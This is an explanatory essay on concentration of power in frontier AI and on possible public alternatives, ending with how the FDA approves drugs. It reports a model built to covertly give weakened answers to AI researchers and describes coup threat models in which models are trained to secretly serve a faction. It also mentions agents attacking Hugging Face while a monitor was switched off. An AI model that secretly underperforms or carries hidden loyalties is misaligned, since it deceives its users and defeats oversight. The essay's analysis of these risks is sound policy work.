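Developing a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $10 billion on a model and that serving each customer costs $20 a year. With 100 million customers, it needs $120 from each to break even in the first year. A newcomer that spends the same but attracts only 10 million customers needs $1,020 from each. The newcomer must find a cheaper way to build the model, serve a market the leader ignores, or persuade investors to cover years of losses.

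Economists call this an economy of scale, and it can benefit customers as long as several large companies remain. Otherwise, Brookings warns of the usual harms, including high prices and less competition in research. A few dominant employers could also hold down researchers' pay. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, concluded that industry consolidation threatened American competitiveness.

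Some AI developers depend on competitors for chips and cloud services, as Anthropic does on Google. In principle, Google could charge Anthropic more or keep the best machines for itself. Doing so could reduce the value of Google's large stake in Anthropic, but that stake also gives Google less reason to compete hard against the company.

Terms of use are a more direct barrier. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to develop competing models. This matters more than it would for most products because AI models are now tools for building AI models. Anthropic uses Claude to write most of its own code but bars rivals from using it to build theirs.

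### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went further than a ban with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. If a user asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. But for restricted questions about biology or cybersecurity, it openly passed the user to a less capable model.

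*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which named three ways Anthropic could apply the limits. The company could alter the user's request before the model received it, steer the model's internal activity as it wrote, or change its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

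Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this danger was.

Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

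Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to Claude directly instead get a refusal with a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and block fewer innocent requests, and that it allowed an earlier launch.

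That explanation is plausible, but the hidden version could also have corrupted research. How well a model can do AI research is one of the central questions in AI safety, and a scientist measuring this in Fable 5 might have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real ability.

The quick reversal is evidence that public criticism can restrain a frontier developer, but the criticism worked only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and the restriction itself remains. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial, and that its serious mistake was to hide what it was doing. That is a reasonable view of an ordinary company's rights, but the restriction is oddly targeted for a safety measure. It treats cautious and reckless laboratories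 alike because it filters requests by subject, and Anthropic exempts itself. Outsiders can't tell how far the policy serves to protect the public rather than Anthropic's lead.

### How secure is the lead?

People who worry less about competition reply that no company has kept the lead for long. Stanford HAI counts more notable models from Google than from anyone else since 2014, with Meta second and OpenAI third. In 2025, OpenAI released more than Google or Meta, and Meta released fewer than Anthropic or xAI, both founded in the 2020s. These counts measure output, not quality or market share, but they show that newcomers with enough money can still reach the top group.

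Customers also have some power. Anthropic stores Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its safety filters can work. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this. Few customers are as large as Microsoft, but any customer can switch models more easily than it could switch railways.

Defenders add that prices fall and that open-weight models soon catch up. In 2025, a small open model matched xAI's much larger Grok 4 on several tests, which supports both points because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If every lead lasts only months, no developer can charge a monopoly price for long.

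But the sharp rise in Anthropic's margins is harder to reconcile with fierce price competition, since we would expect rivals undercutting each other to keep margins low. The high margins may be temporary, and the company needs them to pay for research.

The reply also addresses only part of Howard's complaint. Five companies can compete hard for customers while all of them keep outsiders away from frontier research. Even a short lead may be valuable if the leader's best model helps to build the next one, which was Howard's concern.

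### Power over states and citizens

Political power is the most speculative of these concerns and potentially the most serious. A government that relies on a company's models for its offices or its army has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. If citizens get much of their information from a few models, the makers of those models gain some influence over what they believe. A company can gain this kind of leverage without threatening anyone, because people will anticipate what might happen if it withdrew its service.

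In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger, that a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and those people can refuse, resign or warn the public. If AI systems could do their work, the group might no longer need them. A leader could openly make the systems obey him alone. Someone at a developer could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group, and it could keep doing so after the government adopted it. Or a few people could keep the strongest abilities in hacking or strategy to themselves. When fewer people control the best models, fewer have to agree to any of these plots.

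Nobody has carried out a coup this way, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace people in far more jobs than they do now. But what developers already do gives parts of it some support. A model might refuse to help, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the July attack on Hugging Face, but a developer can remove that tendency, as Anthropic did for its biology tests. The Fable 5 episode showed that a company can design a model to serve selected users badly without telling them. The case was mild and publicly disclosed, but a hidden loyalty would also depend on users being unable to notice the difference.

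Anthropic's system card discusses the risk that a misaligned Claude, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could undermine decisions inside major governments or research at other AI developers. Anthropic judges the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low. It also treats AI that could replace whole teams of top researchers as a possible threat to the global balance of power, and concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to having that ability. It is sensible to examine these risks, but Anthropic is one of the companies that would gain power from such AI.

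### Konwinski's case against concentration

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski responds to people who accept concentration for the sake of safety. He agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that restricting access can therefore seem reasonable. But he objects that a few private companies then decide who may work at the frontier, what they may study and how much the public may see. He compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who held power as well as what people could buy.

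Konwinski thinks the worst thing about the Fable 5 policy was Anthropic's assumption that the choice was its to make, rather than the choice itself. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many of the people who run the laboratories thoughtful.

He also argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it. He cites the internet as a precedent for keeping a technology open, because its designers chose protocols that anyone could build on when large telecommunications companies would have preferred closed systems. He proposes a well-funded research commons shared by universities, companies and the public.

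The argument about who decides is strong, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad motives. The safety argument is less complete. A few companies build most of the world's large airliners, yet flying became very safe, largely because outside investigators examine crashes and regulators can ground a plane. Aviation is therefore better evidence for letting outsiders find mistakes than for having many builders. The internet is an imperfect precedent too. Anyone could run its protocols cheaply, whereas a frontier model costs billions to train. Open protocols also didn't stop Google and Amazon from using them to become giant companies. Konwinski doesn't call for unconditional openness, but he doesn't explain how his commons would admit many more researchers while keeping dangerous abilities from the wrong people.

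### Can governments keep the companies in check?

A company has no army, police or courts, and a government with all three can still force it to obey. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after launch, following a federal export-control directive. AI developers did not have enough leverage over Washington to prevent this.

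This is a good answer to the fear that companies will soon rule over states, at least for companies in the United States. It is less useful to a small country that depends on foreign models and has little leverage over the companies that make them. It also raises the worry that a government could pressure those companies into helping it misuse AI. If only five companies hold the most capable models, a good government can supervise the industry more easily, but a bad one can also take it over more easily.

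Moving frontier research into a state laboratory would remove the private owners but put the strongest models under the same authority as the army and police. Officials who misuse those models may control the prosecutors whom a company's executives have to fear. In a democracy, elections, courts and the legislature give citizens a hold over officials that they don't have over a private developer, so the danger depends heavily on how well those institutions work. This danger is a serious objection to nationalising frontier research, but a much weaker one to an outside reviewer who can delay a model's release without being able to use the model or give it orders.

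## Who else could do frontier research?

Several proposals would move frontier research out of private companies, or at least open it to others. Public compute for universities, a research commons, nonprofit laboratories and a European "CERN for AI" would add researchers while leaving the existing companies as they are. A single national project would absorb those companies, and an exclusive international consortium would bar them from the most dangerous work.

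| Proposal | Owner | Who would pay | Who would have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Universities, public computing centres and companies that lend machines | Governments and companies | Researchers and teachers who apply |
| Research commons | Undecided | Governments, philanthropists and companies | Researchers from universities and industry |
| Nonprofit laboratory | No shareholders; a board runs it | Donors and governments | The laboratory decides |
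| CERN for AI | Member governments | The EU, member governments and some companies | Members, with full members seeing more |
| Single national project | A government, or one company working closely with it | Mostly the government | The government and the project decide |
| Exclusive international consortium | Member states | Member states | Member states share the benefits |

Cost is the main obstacle to building frontier models without a frontier developer's customers and investors. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or roughly $137 million a day.

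### Public compute for universities

The simplest way for a government to help university researchers is to give them time on powerful computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency, launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply to it for compute, data, models and training. GovExec (2026) reports that the resource was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's work. By NSF's count, it has involved more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners since its launch.

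Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the resource with a partner in Texas. The money pays for a single national portal, user support and coordination among the organisations that supply the machines. The same sum would buy about six hours of OpenAI's compute, though the comparison is a little unfair because the machines come from other federal, academic and private budgets. The federal task force that designed the resource asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, which would buy about 19 days of OpenAI's compute.

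The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, so it divided its capacity into many small shares. That suits academics, because most of their papers on large models need only a few chips. Small shares aren't enough to train a frontier model, which takes one enormous cluster working on one job for months. The resource also relies on companies that its users may want to study, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and companies that lend it computers could withdraw them.

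European governments own more of their machines but started far behind. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, mostly of an older generation. Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The EU has since backed "AI factories", computing centres for start-ups and researchers, but it capped the compute investment in each at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best processors in early 2025. OpenAI was then building clusters of more than 100,000.

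Larger "gigafactories" are meant to close some of the gap. They are due to receive €20 billion of InvestAI, the EU's €200 billion investment drive, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* assigns them the whole €200 billion, apparently by mistake. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The British government has promised to expand the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030, but OpenAI's compute is growing too.

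### A research commons

Konwinski's research commons is a more ambitious proposal, which academic and industry researchers resolved to build at an event called Open Frontier in mid-2026. Konwinski says it would need frontier-scale compute, access to state-of-the-art models, excellent staff and operational support. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest companies, but he hopes this would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook.

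This hope has some basis, as the Allen Institute's small open model showed. But Konwinski doesn't specify a budget, legal form or host institution, so nobody can yet judge whether the commons would be more like a university computing service or a sixth frontier developer. It would also need access to state-of-the-art models, which is awkward because it would have to ask the companies for them until it could train its own.

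Asawa and Gonzalez propose similar nonprofit institutions, which would also train researchers and give policymakers advice that doesn't come from a frontier developer. They accept that some companies may keep their models' weights private, but a trusted researcher could examine those weights in a secure setting, under rules that the company couldn't change at will.

Asawa and Gonzalez also raise the most obvious objection to their plan, that some frontier developers started out with much the same aims. Those organisations took investors' money because research was so expensive, and this led to conflicts of interest. Asawa and Gonzalez think permanent support from governments, philanthropists and industry would prevent this from happening again. But permanent support is hard to promise when costs are rising this fast, and industry funding could bring back some of the same conflicts.

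### LawZero and the nonprofit route

The best-funded recent attempt at an independent laboratory is LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Early donors included the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. Total funding had passed $35 million by the time of a later grant, reported in The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

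Canada and Germany named LawZero as a possible joint project in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September they promised it up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026). Even counted as US dollars, the full C$300 million would pay for little more than two days of OpenAI's compute.

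LawZero can hope to do something useful with so few resources because it isn't trying to build a better agent. Its planned system, Scientist AI, would answer questions and show its reasoning but have no goals of its own. It could also supervise other companies' agents by estimating how likely each action was to cause harm before the agent took it, and blocking the action if that probability was above a set limit. An attempt to break into a stranger's server, for example, should score high and be blocked.

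It is unclear whether this works at the frontier, because the supervisor has to understand what a very capable agent is doing. A supervisor also helps only if developers turn it on, and OpenAI left its own monitoring system off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. LawZero could invent a much better system and still have no power to make OpenAI run it.

LawZero's independence is also less clear than it was. It chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from "market and government pressures", as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes. The Canadian and German governments now provide most of its money, and their ministers praise the project for strengthening national sovereignty as well as for safety. This gives LawZero a reason to keep both governments satisfied, though public funding needn't compromise a laboratory, as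 many universities show.

### A CERN for AI

Governments founded CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 and still share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the proposals into five concepts.

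The most detailed European proposal is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. EU and other European Economic Area countries would found the institution with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of national representatives would control strategy, and the institution's managers would run it day to day. Full members could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and see only lower-security work. At least a quarter of the money and compute would go to fundamental research, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers.

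The laboratory would license some of its models to companies, which would serve the customers. It would also rent out spare compute. The blueprint recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public–private research that can set its own salaries and accept money from several sources. EuroHPC, which is a Joint Undertaking, started work ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation like the original CERN could take years to set up.

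In 2024, Juijn and colleagues proposed a budget to give Europe competitive compute, estimated at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The full three-year sum is now less than OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the richest developer won't necessarily win, and cites the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with fewer resources. But AI chips last about four years on average, so the members would also have to keep paying for replacements to maintain their computing capacity.

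The original CERN had an easier task in one respect, because no company was offering its physicists shares worth millions of dollars or building a bigger accelerator. Europe already struggles to keep its AI researchers. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of those who attended graduate school there stay to work, and more than 13% leave for the United States.

The institution would also judge its own safety. Its managers and an internal board would write its safety framework, starting from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the governments that owned the institution would approve it.

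Europe has built at most parts of a CERN for AI. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success through AI gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman later told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the plan was normally for EU countries, which could leave out Switzerland. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that Europe needs a real research centre and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of one. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful that RAISE, a planned European resource for AI in science, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well.

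### One Western project or several?

Only a government could merge the existing developers into one national project, and money would be less of a problem if it did. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five American frontier developers together used about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, but the American developers are still separate companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a looser version, a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership.

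Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of having one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The paper covers the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Combining Western developers into a single project would reduce racing between them, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete with each other and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and try to look more responsible. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of its break-in prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins of its own, and a single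 project would have had no rival to prompt such a search.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute could speed up American work, and a bigger lead would give the United States more time to pause before the most dangerous step. If merging turned a six-month lead into a twelve-month one, the project could stop for most of a year to do safety research and still finish first. But China might merge its own developers in response and cancel the gain. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause even with a comfortable lead.

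On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought concludes that one project would probably make theft harder for most criminals and small states, but may not do much against China, which has the skill to attack and would have even more reason to try. The government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

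Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing developers have to sell their best models, or something close to them, to keep their customers, but a single project could keep its best system to itself. Fewer outside experts would then be able to notice if someone had trained the system to secretly serve a particular person, and the project would probably work very closely with the government. Designers could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting the project's right to make money or lobby politicians. But these limits would be policy choices that an extremely powerful project might ignore, whereas competing companies are under pressure to sell whether or not they want to.

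The paper's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that a single project would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater, and that merging projects would reduce it, could accept Forethought's reasoning about power and still want one project.

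The paper says its guess could also be wrong if governments won't regulate several companies well. That is a serious possibility, since in 2026 voluntary promises weakened under competition and California had to sue for answers. But the suspension of two Claude models showed that the federal government can control a company without owning it.

Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is designed. A national project could do only the expensive early training and the safety tests, then share its models with competing companies. Or several developers could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second design would keep the rivalry that Forethought values while restraining it.

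### An international consortium with exclusive rights

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the most far-reaching proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, ban all other advanced AI development on their territory and share the benefits. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as a model that reads medical scans.

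This would end the race if every important country joined. It would also concentrate power more than any other proposal here, and governments would need to agree on who ran the laboratory and who could use its results. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately leave aside whether states would accept such a ban. If China or the United States stayed out, the ban would mostly hold back the countries that obeyed it.

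Enforcement might be possible for a while, because frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips and inspectors could track them from TSMC, which makes almost all of them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres each year.

No such consortium exists, and its supporters have not agreed on a budget that could be compared with a private developer's. Governments have shown more interest in international supervision. TVN24 reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September 2026 for a world body to oversee the AI industry independently of the companies. Under his proposal, private companies would still do the research.

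### Could AI copy the division of labour in medicine?

One less drastic option is the arrangement in medicine, where the public pays for much of the basic science and companies turn it into products. In *Contribution of NIH Funding to New Drug Approvals 2010–2016* (2018), Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues measured the contribution of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

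The researchers started with all 210 drugs with a new active ingredient that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2016. For each drug, they searched a database of medical papers twice, once for the drug and once for its target, the molecule in the body on which it acts. They found about 131,000 papers on the drugs and nearly 2 million on 151 known targets. Then they checked which papers came from research funded by NIH grants.

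NIH money contributed to research connected with all 210 drugs. It supported more than 600,000 of the papers, or 29%, through grants that totaled over $100 billion between 2000 and 2016. More than 90% of the funding went to work on the targets. For drugs that companies designed to hit a known target, the public research on the target generally came before the research on the drug, as expected if companies build on public science.

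The study shows a connection but doesn't prove that each drug needed the public money. It counts a paper on a drug's target even if nobody at the company read it, and much of the research would have been worth paying for without the drug. The study also didn't measure what the companies spent. Still, its results make it hard to describe the drug industry as a purely private achievement.

Part of AI research could work the same way. Public researchers could study how models represent knowledge, how to test them and which training methods make them more reliable, and companies could use the results in products. This research often starts on small models, which universities can afford. Under the blueprint for a CERN for AI, the institution would similarly license its models and leave most customers to companies.

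The division is less natural in AI, though. A biologist can discover a drug target without making a drug, but some of the most important questions about frontier models arise only once a company has built one. Universities therefore need the expensive product to do the basic science. Companies also already do some of the fundamental research that public grants fund in medicine, such as Google's work on the transformer.

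The federal government has also spent much less on AI than on medical research. The $100 billion in the study was about a fifth of the NIH's budget over the period, which implies a total of roughly $30 billion a year. Federal spending on AI in 2021 was about a twentieth of that. The NIH's $30 billion a year is slightly more than OpenAI is likely to spend on research compute in 2026, so a rich country could pay for public AI science at roughly the frontier scale if it gave AI research the same priority as medical research.

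Governments would also need to get something back from the companies. To get a patent, a drug company has to publish how its invention works, and in return it can stop competitors from copying the drug for some years. Asawa and Gonzalez cite patents as proof that society can find a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure. AI developers read public research freely but publish less and less about their own largest models. If governments pay for more basic AI science without asking for anything in return, the companies will benefit most, since they have the compute to apply it. A government could, for example, make a developer's public contracts or subsidised compute depend on giving independent researchers secure access to its models.

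## How are drug companies regulated?

Drug companies test new medicines themselves, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly judges the evidence they submit. The company plans the trials, pays for them and gathers the results, and it stands to make a great deal of money if the FDA approves the drug. The FDA's power comes from setting the terms of the trials and being able to block the drug's sale.

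Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system *approval regulation*. A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a step such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The regulator needs both the power to require tests and the power to refuse approval. If the FDA could demand trials but never refuse a drug, companies could run poor trials and sell the drug anyway, and if it could not demand trials, it would often have to guess which drugs to refuse.

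### Before anyone takes the drug

A company with a new pill for high blood pressure first tests the active ingredient on cells and animals to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The FDA doesn't run these tests, but it sets minimum standards for the staff, facilities, equipment and written plans, according to the agency's *Step 2*. Sometimes the company can instead submit data from earlier human trials, or from sales in a country whose population is relevant to the American one, according to *Pre-Clinical Research*, an archived guide to the FDA's requirements.

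To test the pill on people, the company must then send the FDA an *Investigational New Drug application* (IND). The FDA's *Step 3* lists the contents, including the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for each study. A team with a doctor, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. If the FDA does nothing in that time, the application takes effect under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011).

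To prevent the trial, the FDA has to order a *clinical hold*. It can do so if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the doctors aren't qualified. Holds are rare. More often the FDA sends comments on the design, and the company can ignore them as long as the trial meets federal standards.

Even if the FDA doesn't object, an *institutional review board* must also approve the trial, as Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains. This is an ethics committee that often belongs to the hospital or university where the trial will take place. It protects the volunteers by checking whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent form describes them honestly.

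In the federal rules, eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, the company is the *sponsor* and the doctors who give the drug to volunteers are the *investigators*. A sponsor can hire a contractor to design the trial, monitor it and prepare the paperwork. The people who treat the volunteers therefore often don't work for the company, but the company starts the trial and takes responsibility for it.

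### Three phases of human trials

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases, with more people in each. The figures in the table are the FDA's.

| Phase | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Look for signs of benefit and for common short-term side effects |
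| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Show whether the drug works, and find rarer or slower harms |

In phase I, healthy volunteers would take rising doses of the blood-pressure pill. (Companies test cancer drugs on patients from the start.) In phase II, a few hundred people with high blood pressure would take it. In phase III, the company would typically split a much larger group at random, give the pill to one half and a dummy pill or an existing treatment to the other, and compare the two groups.

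By the FDA's figures, if 100 drugs enter phase I trials, 70 reach phase II, 23 reach phase III and six or seven pass. The FDA's figure for phase III may be too pessimistic. CenterWatch, a trade publication on clinical trials, reports that 38% of phase III trials failed over a decade. If drugs failed at the same rate as trials, about 14 of the 100 would pass. On either estimate, most drugs that companies test on people never reach the market.

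In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also means they can't tell whether one group is doing worse. A *data monitoring board*, a group of outside doctors and statisticians, can see each group's results while the trial is running. It may recommend stopping early because the drug is hurting people, or because it works so well that withholding it from the other group would be wrong. The company usually appoints the board and decides whether to follow its advice. The FDA, by contrast, can order the company to suspend a trial already under way, which is called a clinical hold. The company also has to report serious side effects to the FDA as they appear.

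During the trials, the company may not sell the pill, test the market for it or advertise it as safe or effective. It may charge volunteers only with the FDA's written permission, and only enough to recover its direct costs. Ken Getz of Tufts University told CenterWatch that most drugs spend five to seven years in human trials, at a typical direct cost of several hundred million dollars. A company therefore has a strong reason to finish the trials quickly.

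### The application and the decision

If the trials go well, the company files a *New Drug Application*, which has to include every study, favourable or not, from the first animal tests to phase III. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the reviewers then have 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug, according to the FDA's *Step 4*.

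FDA reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate and whether the company can make the drug to a consistent quality (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, 2013). Each specialist examines one part of the application, and a supervisor in the same field checks the work. Because the system relies on the company's own evidence, it is very important that inspectors also visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data.

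For a difficult case, often the first drug of a new kind, the FDA may ask an *advisory committee* of outside experts for its opinion. The committee includes a patient representative, meets in public and hears comments from anyone who wants to speak. The FDA usually follows the committee's advice but doesn't have to. A senior FDA official makes the final decision.

A refusal comes as a *complete response letter*, which tells the company that the FDA can't approve the application in its current form (Pharmacy Times, 2025). The company can answer the objections, run more trials, appeal or give up. BioSpace's *FDA names new temp leader, Summit rebounds from rejection* describes two recent examples of the agency's power. In November 2026 the FDA rejected an application from Summit Therapeutics for one type of lung cancer. It also postponed its decision on a kidney drug from Vertex by three months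 because Vertex had sent important new information late in the review.

If the FDA approves the drug, it and the company agree on a label that describes the evidence and how to use the drug. The company may market the drug only for the uses on the label, but doctors may prescribe it for others.

### How much evidence is enough?

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. For decades the FDA took this to mean at least two successful trials, and it still describes the requirement that way on its page for patients. But in 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with supporting evidence, such as results from a related disease or from similar drugs.

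Approval based on one trial has since become common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, approvals were most often based on one study. Companies also sponsored a growing share of the studies. Kaplan worries that the evidence is getting weaker, although one large, careful trial can be more convincing than two small ones.

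In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that a single trial would be the default standard for approving drugs. Makary was then head of the FDA, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Both left within months, and the acting commissioner later wrote that an article by the pair "did not communicate FDA policy", according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). New draft guidance in June treated one trial plus supporting evidence as a routine option but did not make it the default.

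Politics can also affect who makes the decision. In 2025 Makary launched a scheme to speed up reviews of drugs that matched national priorities, and a council of political appointees oversaw those reviews. The council had gone dormant by November 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, which summarises internal documents that Reuters reviewed. An FDA spokesperson said the scheme was continuing and career staff were evaluating the applications.

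The agency also lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025, and at least ten people held the top posts at its two main review centres between January 2025 and May 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. In early December 2026 it still had no confirmed commissioner. The agency still has its veto, but companies find it harder to know what evidence will satisfy it when the people in charge keep changing.

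### What a trial can miss

Even a good trial can't prove that a drug is safe for everyone. Suppose 3,000 people take the blood-pressure pill and none suffers serious harm. If the true risk of serious harm is *p*, the chance that one person avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 3,000 do is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If the risk were above 1 in 1,000, at least one case would therefore have appeared at least 95% of the time. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 1 in 1,000. A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the number of people who took the drug. If only half of the 3,000 took the drug and the rest were a comparison group, the limit doubles to about 1 in 500.

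A risk of 1 in 1,000 may seem small to one patient, but if 10 million people take the pill, it means 10,000 people seriously harmed. A drug with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would still harm 1,000 of them, and there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 users would not find a single case. Reliably catching a risk that small would take about 30,000 users.

Harm is also harder to detect than the calculation suggests, because doctors may not recognise it as a side effect. If the pill slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, which are already common in people with high blood pressure, a few extra cases could easily look like chance. The volunteers may also be healthier than later patients, and some harms take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

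The FDA therefore relies on *post-market surveillance*, which means monitoring drugs for harm after their release. Companies must report the side effects they learn of, and the FDA can require further trials, known as phase IV, often with several thousand people. It also inspects factories and searches health databases for patterns. If it finds a problem, it can change the label, issue a warning or take the drug off the market. In November 2026, for example, it warned of a rare eye condition linked to GLP-1 products, a group that includes popular weight-loss drugs, according to RAPS's *This Week*.

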